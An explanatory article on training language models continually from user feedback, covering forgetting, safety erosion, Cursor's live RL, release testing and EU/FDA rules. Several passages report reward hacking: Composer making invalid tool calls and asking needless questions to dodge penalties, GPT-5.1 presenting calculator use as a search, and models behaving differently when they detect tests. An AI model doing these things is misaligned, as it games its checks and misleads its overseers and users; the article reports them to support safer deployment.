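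A long series of updates can damage a model in several ways. One is through errors that reinforce themselves, but the others can happen even if no update teaches the model anything wrong.

| Problem | What happens | Possible if every lesson is correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing error | The model learns a mistake, repeats it and trains on the repetitions | No |
| Forgetting | The model loses an ability that the new lessons don't exercise | Yes |
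| Narrowing | Most lessons come from tasks the model already does well, so it improves there and gets worse elsewhere | Yes |
| Loss of safety behaviour | The model complies with harmful requests it used to refuse | Yes |

### A model that trains every night

Most studies of learning from feedback stop after one or a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models through up to 365 days of nightly training. It is a single-author preprint, and all of its users are simulated.

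The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each run, which Kongsilp calls a "life", repeated a daily cycle. The model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts would become lessons. At night, a training program adjusted a LoRA adapter to make the model imitate those lessons and recent ones from earlier nights. Kongsilp ran 127 lives, which lasted from 14 days to a year in the main experiments.

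Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the 0.6-billion-parameter model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. Its exam score was its average score, from 0 to 100, on 50 shopping tasks it never trained on. Before training it scored about 13, mainly because it ran out of steps before buying anything in about 80% of the tasks.

The first experiment compared judges over 14 days, with five lives for each, although one self-judging life crashed early.

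| Judge | How it chooses lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Uses the benchmark's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | Follows a rule that knows what kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Reviews its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Also reads the user's reaction | 23.1 |
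| None | The model never trains | 14.2 |

The two self-judging versions had averaged 55 and 45 on day 7, so they lost about half their score in the second week. A developer who measured only the first week would have concluded that the training was working.

Scores didn't recover with more time. In year-long lives, the self-judging model that also read the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14. It ended the year at 5, with three of the five lives at 0. A single life judged by the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after day 14. Kongsilp also tried lowering the learning rate over time and adding new adapters while freezing the old ones, but every adapter design lost more than a quarter of its peak score by day 14.

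Mistaken self-approval may explain the decline, since 17 to 47% of the lessons in the self-judging lives were failed attempts, but this share only weakly separated the good self-judging lives from the bad ones. Retries may also have caused some of the decline. When any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model got a second try, and a successful one supplied a lesson and a pair of answers for DPO. Kongsilp didn't run a self-judging model without retries.

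### Polite failures

Using a separate judge avoids having a model grade itself. Kongsilp built one from another 0.6-billion-parameter model, with frozen weights, to interpret users' reactions. It was given the user's request, next move and words, but never the purchase. With users who reacted plainly, the first version of this judge found at most seven lessons per life in 14 days, but four of the five lives still reached scores of 34 to 59.

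The next experiment used a new version of the reader and more realistic users, who might complain politely, answer vaguely, or say thanks and give up. Two of the five lives reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

On the first night, the model in each of those three runs was trained on one to three conversations in which the shopper gave up politely and the reader scored the failure as a success. In one, a shopper had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the top score, with 92% confidence, so the model was trained on an example of not buying. A model that doesn't buy fails more often, and some of those failures also end in polite thanks. In the three collapsed runs, 96 to 100% of all the training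 examples were failed attempts.

A larger reader may not solve this, because the 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the reader's training data mistook about half of its own sarcastic and politely unhappy messages for approval.

Kongsilp's third version scores a reaction only if it first classifies the reaction as a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. The test wasn't independent, because the labelling guide for the third version contained an example almost identical to the loafers reply.

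Four of the five lives with this version scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the lives judged by the true outcome. Their scores then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, by which time they did no better than self-judging models. The fifth life collapsed after learning from a single give-up on its first night.

Wrong lessons don't obviously explain the fade, since only 2 to 10% of the lessons in those lives were failed attempts. The caution that kept failures out also reduced lessons to about 2 a day, compared with 20 or 21 in lives judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp does not identify the cause and proposes testing a life judged by the true outcome but limited to 2 lessons a day.

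### What the correlation of −0.81 means

Across 97 WebShop lives of 14 days, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. Without the lives judged by the true outcome, the correlation weakens to −0.61.

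Part of the correlation is circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges. Suppose a judge always accepts 50% of successes and 5% of failures, and the model trains on the accepted answers. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, failures make up 6% of the answers it trains on. If its success rate drops to 10% for any reason, they make up 47%, even though the judge is as accurate as before. A larger share of failures in the training data can therefore be a result of a decline as well as a cause.

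The first night gives better evidence of cause, because every life starts at about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives that used a reaction reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of them ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that life had never learned anything.

These runs may make learning look more fragile than it is, because the skill was so simple. A few examples can teach a model to click "Buy Now", and evidently a few can also teach it to stop. Models judged by the true outcome learned to complete a purchase on 99% of exam tasks, but the products they bought matched the requests no better than before.

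### Failures that the customer thanked

Kongsilp's shoppers always knew whether the purchase was right. The last experiment instead used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes airline bookings, shop orders or phone plans. Success depends on the final state of a database that the customers, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, never see.

The third reader also judged these conversations, and about 80% of those it accepted were failures. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it warmly, and the reader rated the conversation a success with 99% confidence. The reader correctly interpreted the customer as satisfied, but the customer didn't know that the task was incomplete.

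If customers are equally likely to thank an agent whether it succeeds or fails, selecting the conversations where they thanked it doesn't filter out failures. If the agent fails 80% of the time, 80% of the thanked conversations will be failures. Before any training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed only about a quarter of its exam tasks.

On airline tasks, thanks were a misleading sign of success. In conversations recorded before any learning, the reader accepted 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures. If every conversation it didn't accept is counted as flagged, its error multiplier was −0.24, compared with 0.44 on shop orders. This may be because some airline requests should be refused, and customers seldom welcome a refusal.

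The table gives the share of exam tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed before and after 30 days of training. The model practised airline and shop tasks but never phone-plan tasks.

| Judge | Airline | Shop orders | Phone plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |

Every lesson behind the second row was correct, so the changes it shows may be narrowing and forgetting. About 72% of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded more often, although the training set had more than twice as many shop tasks. The model improved on airline tasks and lost much of its ability with phone plans. With only three lives per judge and 40 exam tasks, the small drop on shop orders could be chance. Kongsilp also ran no lives without training on this benchmark to compare these results with.

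### Does learning from its own answers protect a model?

Other researchers have studied forgetting in larger models, mostly over a single round of training. They compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate answers that someone else supplies.

In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained models on one task and measured the average change on several others, including two sets of safety tests. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points.

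| Trained task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. Chen and colleagues trace the difference in forgetting to on-policy data, because GRPO caused about as little forgetting without its KL penalty in nearly every test. Imitation also caused little forgetting when the model wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass through the training data. This is encouraging for services that update in batches, since their data comes from an only slightly older version of the model.

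In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain why on-policy data reduces forgetting. A task usually has many good solutions, and a model learning from its own answers tends to settle on one close to what it already does. Training on supplied answers can pull it towards a distant solution that is no better. In a small test with images of digits, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in language models it explained 71%. Training a model to imitate answers chosen to minimize this divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the size of the divergence seems to matter more than the training method. However, Chen and colleagues found that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments.

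Losses that are hard to see after one round of training can add up over later rounds. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues took models that read images and text and trained them on five tasks in succession, from medical questions to financial charts. The table shows average accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

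| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, but still a good deal. The KL penalty improved this model's final accuracy but didn't help consistently across the three model sizes tested. Luo and colleagues point out that training programs calculate the penalty on questions from the current task, while forgetting happens on earlier tasks. For example, a penalty calculated on questions about moons does little to preserve a model's answers about medicine.

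On-policy data therefore reduces forgetting in each update but does not prevent it over many updates. Kongsilp's models also learned from their own recent answers, and their phone-plan scores still fell.

### Safety can wear away without harmful lessons

Training can also damage a model's ability to refuse dangerous requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. Safety declined in every model, and tests during training showed that the loss accumulated.

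*SEABench* (2026) criticizes this work for comparing safety before and after the updates without establishing that the updates caused particular failures. Chance or some other difference might explain some of them. This criticism weakens the evidence about individual failures more than the evidence for the downward trend in safety.

Harmless training examples can have the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on innocuous datasets partly removed models' safety guardrails. One study it cites found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened the guardrails most. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that a filter for toxic text would pass all of these examples.

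Researchers have proposed several explanations for why further training can make a model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* summarizes one, in which a safe model's weights lie within a "safe basin", a region of settings that preserve its safety, and training for another goal can move them out of it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal, which it says would also explain why safety can be recovered. If so, a model that has stopped refusing may still have much of what it needs to refuse.

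Most of this evidence concerns supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues measured small average losses under GRPO, which suggests that on-policy training does less damage, but an average over several tasks could hide a larger drop in safety. A service that updates nightly would need to test separately whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, even if its users never make any.

### A fixed reference and a moving one

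How well a KL penalty limits drift over many updates depends on which model it uses as the reference. A developer can compare each night's model with the original model or with the previous night's.

Take the scorer whose multiplier was 0.8 on most topics and −0.4 on a few. With a penalty of weight 1, training moved the log-odds of a truthful answer by twice the multiplier and then settled. With a fixed reference, every later round ends in the same place. With a moving one, each round adds the same amount again:

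log-odds after n rounds = starting log-odds + 2n × multiplier

The table shows the share of truthful answers for a model that starts at 60%.

| Rounds | Most topics, fixed reference | Most topics, moving reference | Faulty topics, fixed reference | Faulty topics, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 97% | 40% | 23% |
| 5 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 40% | 3% |

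The moving reference limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. After five rounds, the model has gone as far as it would have with a fixed reference and a penalty one-fifth as strong. The fixed reference stops the damage at 40%, but also keeps the model from exceeding 88% on topics where the scorer is reliable.

Developers who want long training runs update the reference model, the earlier copy that the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that this penalty increasingly dominated training until the updates became very small. Periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model let the model keep improving.

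*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to replace the reference model regularly. If the reference stays fixed, a strong penalty for moving away from it keeps the model far from the best answers. A penalty weak enough for the model to reach them can also let the probability of the best answer fall almost to zero first, even while the average score rises, and the model may then need exponentially many steps to recover. Replacing the reference regularly lets the model reach the best answers through a series of small moves while the penalty stays strong.

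In this theory, the "best" answer is the one with the highest score. If the scorer rates a false answer highest, a method that reliably finds the highest-scoring answer will reliably produce the false one. Moving the reference is therefore much safer for maths problems with known answers than for conversations scored by whether users say thanks.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report some contrary evidence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When they trained models to write summaries, resetting the reference led to models whose answers the scorer judged more accurately. They attribute this to training settling on weights where small changes barely affect the score, which makes the model less likely to be exploiting a narrow fault in the scorer. But they don't claim that this prevents a model from settling on an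 answer that the scorer consistently misjudges.

Even a fixed reference limits drift only on the subjects that the training questions cover.

### Replay, frozen weights and starting again

Replay, which mixes old examples into each new round of training, is a standard remedy for forgetting, but its value depends on which examples the developer keeps. Kongsilp's training program replayed the 150 most recent training examples, or about 40 to 50 shopping lessons. These covered roughly two days at 20 lessons a day but about three weeks at 2 a day, so an early mistake stayed in training much longer at the slower pace. The life that collapsed under the third reader kept replaying its bad lessons for 60 days.

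Choosing examples evenly from different skills might prevent narrowing, though Kongsilp didn't test this. To use replay, a service must also store old conversations, which may conflict with its privacy promises.

Freezing the main weights and training only an adapter makes damage easy to undo, because removing the adapter restores the original model. But it doesn't keep the model's behaviour close to the original while the adapter is in use. In Kongsilp's work, the main weights never changed, and many of the lives still ended near 0.

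Luo and colleagues' CPO restricts training more selectively, by finding the weights that changed most while the model learned earlier tasks and discouraging further changes to them. Final accuracy was 55.9% with GSPO, 67.3% with CPO, and 56.2% when the same number of randomly chosen weights were protected instead. CPO doesn't need old conversations, but it would protect a falsehood the model had learned just as much as a useful skill.

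A developer can also reset the model itself by periodically discarding the adapter and starting again from the original weights. This removes all accumulated drift and everything the model has learned from the updates. Returning to a recent checkpoint loses less, but it can preserve an error that began before the checkpoint was saved.

The developer could instead keep the stored lessons, delete those that later evidence has shown to be wrong, and train a new adapter on the rest. In Kongsilp's three collapsed lives, removing one to three lessons from the first night and starting again might have been enough to prevent the collapse. In a live service, the developer would have to find the wrong lessons among thousands of others, all of which the scorer had already passed.

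## Testing, releasing and reversing updates

Finding one harmful update among thousands is hard, so developers try to catch a damaged checkpoint before anyone uses it. The best public record of a company attempting this several times a day comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Cursor has described live training for two of them: Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks. All the published figures come from Cursor. They measure how programmers respond to code, so they are weak evidence of whether a chatbot trained the same way would become more truthful.

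### When Tab suggests nothing

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, one for each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the score: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is:

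0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore raises the expected score only when p is above 25%. Similar arithmetic determined when guessing scores better than "I don't know", but here the developer chose the threshold on purpose. Cursor's actual score also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor releases a checkpoint, collects programmers' reactions to it and uses them for the next training step. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

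### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's cycle is longer, at about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described it in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor's editor records what programmers do with Composer's output, and the company collects billions of tokens of these interactions with the current checkpoint. Software turns them into scores, which a training program uses to adjust all the weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

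Cursor hasn't published its scoring formula. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with a response. As in other live training, each request gets only one response, so Cursor needs large batches.

Live training also can't produce a good model from scratch. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Composer therefore learns first in simulated coding environments, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

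Cursor tested the live updates to Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported three results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (time spent waiting) | −10.3% |

All the changes are improvements, but Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Lasting edits and dissatisfied messages may also overlap with the reactions that the training rewards. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness. Still, an edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has had some chance to see whether it works.

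The five-hour cycle may have changed since then. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, as reported in Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### Two ways to escape a bad score

Composer learned to exploit two faults in this system. One involved its calls to tools that read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a negative score.

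Training discarded examples with broken calls, so those examples changed no weights and the calls were never directly rewarded. But every penalty for a failed attempt shifted some probability to the model's other possible outputs, including broken calls, and nothing made those calls less likely again. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. It hasn't said how it discovered the problem.

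The other habit was harder to correct because it was sometimes useful. Part of Composer's score came from the edits it made, and a risky edit could earn a penalty while a clarifying question could not. Composer therefore began to ask questions when an edit looked risky. Programmers want questions when a request is ambiguous, but however often Composer asked, the scoring still made asking the safer choice. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits was declining, and it changed the scoring formula to stabilize the rate. Without that change, the share would have fallen steeply.

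An example shows why Cursor had to watch that number. Suppose programmers make 80 easy requests, for which 95% of Composer's edits last, and 20 risky ones, for which 40% last. If Composer attempts every request, 84 of its 100 edits last. If it answers each risky request with a question instead, it makes only 80 edits, of which 76 last. The share of edits that last rises from 84% to 95%, but programmers end up with eight fewer lasting edits.

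### Do real users make hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since the data collection, the conversion into scores and the scoring formula can all have faults. But they argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a fault they can fix.

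Neither of Cursor's cases shows this happening. Cursor credits monitoring with catching the clarifying questions. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but this couldn't affect the training while Cursor was discarding those examples.

Developers can sometimes detect reward hacking in simulations, even without users to report it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model used a leftover cache file to work out the missing function's signature. In another case, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools.

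A fault can last a long time even when users notice it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits in November 2025 but did not find the numbers alarming. Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4.

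OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a score meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, answers that mentioned the creatures tended to get a higher score. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to responses without it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it also had the habit.

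This was ordinary training between releases, so it tests Cursor's argument only indirectly. A company that retrained every five hours could have removed the faulty score sooner after finding it. But the slow part was tracing a symptom users could see to the score that caused it, and faster updates don't necessarily help with that.

Cursor's argument is most convincing for failures that users can see, such as a program that won't run, and least convincing for false answers that please them.

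### Tests that training never touches

The release process should begin with a held-out test, a set of tasks that neither the training program nor the scorer uses. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a small reproduction of Tab's training that shows why this separation matters. There weren't enough real users, so a DeepSeek model rated code completions from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised the average rating of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times as large. But the same DeepSeek model also rated the completions in the test, so a model that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored higher in both training and the test.

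*How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes CursorBench, Cursor's main test suite. Each task pairs a request from a real session by Cursor's own engineers with the code that the engineers eventually adopted. Many tasks come from private code, which reduces the risk that a model has already trained on the solutions. Cursor refreshes the suite every few months.

A chatbot trained on truthfulness scores would need different tests. They would include factual questions whose answers people had checked against primary sources, and situations where the tester knew what the model represented as true. The developer would also have to check whether an update had made the model forget skills or answer requests it used to refuse.

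Fixed tests tend to miss faults that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that can find some of them. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. It then runs automated checks on the new replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common known kinds will be.

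OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models. It tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including lying about tools, and recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 before releasing the model. Across all releases studied, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were around a factor of 10.

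The method would also have revealed a reward hack that reached users in GPT-5.1, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented the action as a search. OpenAI established this after the hack had reached users, so it is weaker evidence than the predictions for GPT-5.4.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%), but it recognized traditional coding tests almost every time. Cassano says that Composer also sometimes detects that it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently there.

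The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also depends on checks of the model's written reasoning, which would miss deception that the reasoning didn't reveal. A service that trains on its users' conversations would have to keep some of them out of training to replay later.

### Comparing with a version that stays the same

A developer also has to decide which earlier version a new checkpoint must match. Comparing it with the version now in use will reveal a sudden failure but can miss a slow decline.

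Suppose each update lowers a chatbot's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly 90% of the time, chance typically shifts the result by about 1 point, so comparing one version with the next would not reveal the loss. After fifty updates, which take just over ten days at one every five hours, accuracy would be 5 points lower. Comparing the model with a fixed version from before those updates would clearly show the decline.

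The developer should keep the reference version fixed but update the answers to the test questions, so that the test doesn't count corrections as mistakes.

### A few users before everyone

A checkpoint that passes these tests can go to a small share of users while the rest keep the old version. Jain reports that Cursor's experiments on live traffic catch problems that its offline tests miss, such as code that passes an automated grader but works badly for the programmer. RLinf proposes starting with people who volunteer to try new models and releasing the update more widely only if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. Volunteers may not be typical users.

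Rare faults take time to appear in a small group of users. Suppose a service sends 10 million replies a day and gives the new version to 1% of its traffic. In five hours, that version produces about 21,000 replies. A fault that affects one reply in 10,000 would appear about twice on average, with a 12% chance of not appearing. Somebody would still have to recognize it. Waiting a full day would produce about ten examples but would delay the release by almost five update cycles. Cursor hasn't said whether every Composer checkpoint goes to a small group first.

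### Monitoring and rollback

After a full release, the developer monitors the model and prepares to restore an older version if something goes wrong. The most useful measurements are ones that the training doesn't reward, such as the edit rate for Composer. For a chatbot, they might include how often it says "I don't know" and how many claims in a random sample of its answers fail a slow, careful fact-check.

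Restoring old weights can be quick. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplies some of Composer's infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that the system pauses a server for perhaps 30 seconds to load new weights. But OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, and a system that updates every five hours could produce another four or five checkpoints in that time.

Each of those checkpoints would have been trained from the faulty one, so the developer would have to restore a checkpoint from before the fault and remove conversations with the faulty versions from the training data. To do this, it needs a record of the data, scorer and settings used for each checkpoint. Rolling back the model would not correct false answers that users have already acted on.

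### How many faulty versions would get through?

Updating a model every five hours produces 8,760 ÷ 5 = 1,752 versions a year. If 1% of them have a serious fault and the tests miss one in ten of those, about 17.5 faulty versions would be produced each year and about 1.75 would be released. The chance of a year with no faulty release would be about 17%. On a service that sends 10 million replies a day, a faulty version that stayed in use for five hours would produce about 2 million replies.

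These rates are assumptions, since Cursor hasn't published its own. They also don't show that less frequent updates are safer. A monthly release would combine the changes from about 146 five-hour cycles. If each cycle still had a 1% chance of introducing a fault, 77% of the monthly releases would contain at least one. With tests that missed one in ten, the service would still release about one faulty version a year, and might use it for a month. The main benefit of waiting is more time for better tests.

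### What updating after every response removes

A model that changed after every response would be hard to fit into this sequence. By the time a held-out test had finished, the version it measured would no longer be in use. A staged release would fail because each version would exist for only one reply. An A/B test could compare two ways of updating, but not two particular versions.

Monitoring averages over many replies would still work, though it would be harder to identify which update caused a decline. The developer could save a checkpoint every hour and revert to one of them. But that would only limit the damage after users had encountered the fault, because the update would have reached them untested.

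A shared model that updates after every reply and gives 10 million replies a day would be updated 3.65 billion times a year. Even if only one update in a billion caused a serious fault, three or four faulty updates would reach users each year with no test to stop them.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by separating training from release. A private copy of the model could learn from every response as it arrived, while users kept talking to the last version that had passed its tests. Users would again receive updates in batches. The private copy would gradually diverge from the version producing the data, so its training would become less on-policy.

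### Using the same scores without training

A service can also use a score to decide what to do with a single answer, without changing the weights. Jackson and colleagues' account of Tab describes a filter that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot used in 2022. A small separate model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the last suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor considered this approach workable but preferred to train Tab itself, so that the decision could use what the model had learned about code.

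A chatbot could treat suspect answers in several ways. The table shows what happens to 100 questions when the model is right 60% of the time and the scorer, as in the moon example, flags 70% of false answers and 10% of truthful ones.

| Use of the score | Truthful answers shown | False answers shown | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | No warnings |
| Flag suspect answers | 60 | 40 | Warnings on 28 false answers and 6 truthful ones |
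| Withhold suspect answers | 54 | 12 | No answer to 34 questions |
| Re-sample until an answer passes | 82 | 18 | A longer wait, with about 1.5 answers generated per question |

Re-sampling raises accuracy to 82%, the same as one night of training on the answers that passed. A second night of training would raise it further, while re-sampling would keep it at 82%. Re-sampling also keeps the harm from a faulty scorer from growing. On the topics where the scorer flags 60% of truthful answers and 20% of false ones, re-sampling lowers accuracy from 60% to 43% and leaves it there, whereas three nights of training would lower it to 16%. If the developer discovers the fault, it can restore accuracy to 60% at once by switching off the scorer.

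Keeping the scores out of training also keeps the lie detector usable as a test. Re-sampling can still select lies that the detector misses, but the model doesn't learn to produce more of them. In Goodfire's experiment, such checks reduced false claims more than the training did.

These methods have drawbacks that training avoids. The service must score every answer for as long as it uses them, and a web search may keep the user waiting. A user's reaction comes too late to improve the answer that prompted it. Re-sampling does little about a mistake the model makes every time. Withholding the answer would keep the mistake from the user, but the model would need new information or a change to its weights to answer correctly.

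### Legal rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for systems that continue to learn after release, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as "high-risk". This category covers AI used for purposes the law lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and some AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. A general chatbot or coding tool isn't high-risk just because it learns from its users, but a chatbot that an employer uses to rank job applicants could be.

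Article 15 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence a system's future inputs. A model that trains on its own wrong answers is a clear example of what the law calls a "feedback loop". The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, which could include coordinated false ratings.

Article 43 covers the conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements before it goes on the market. Developers carry out many of these checks themselves. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which would be impractical for a model that is updated every five hours. But the article exempts changes to a learning system and its performance if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the original assessment's technical documents.

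A developer might, for example, specify what data the system will learn from and the range within which its accuracy must stay. This exemption does not limit how often the system may update, but a developer can more easily show that accuracy stayed within the planned range for a tested batch of updates than for a model that changes with every response.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

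The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

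Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds a set share of the strokes in a held-out collection of scans. The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, and it allows changes to differ between hospitals. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The scheme covers only medical devices, so it would apply to a chatbot intended to diagnose patients but not to a general assistant that also answers health questions.
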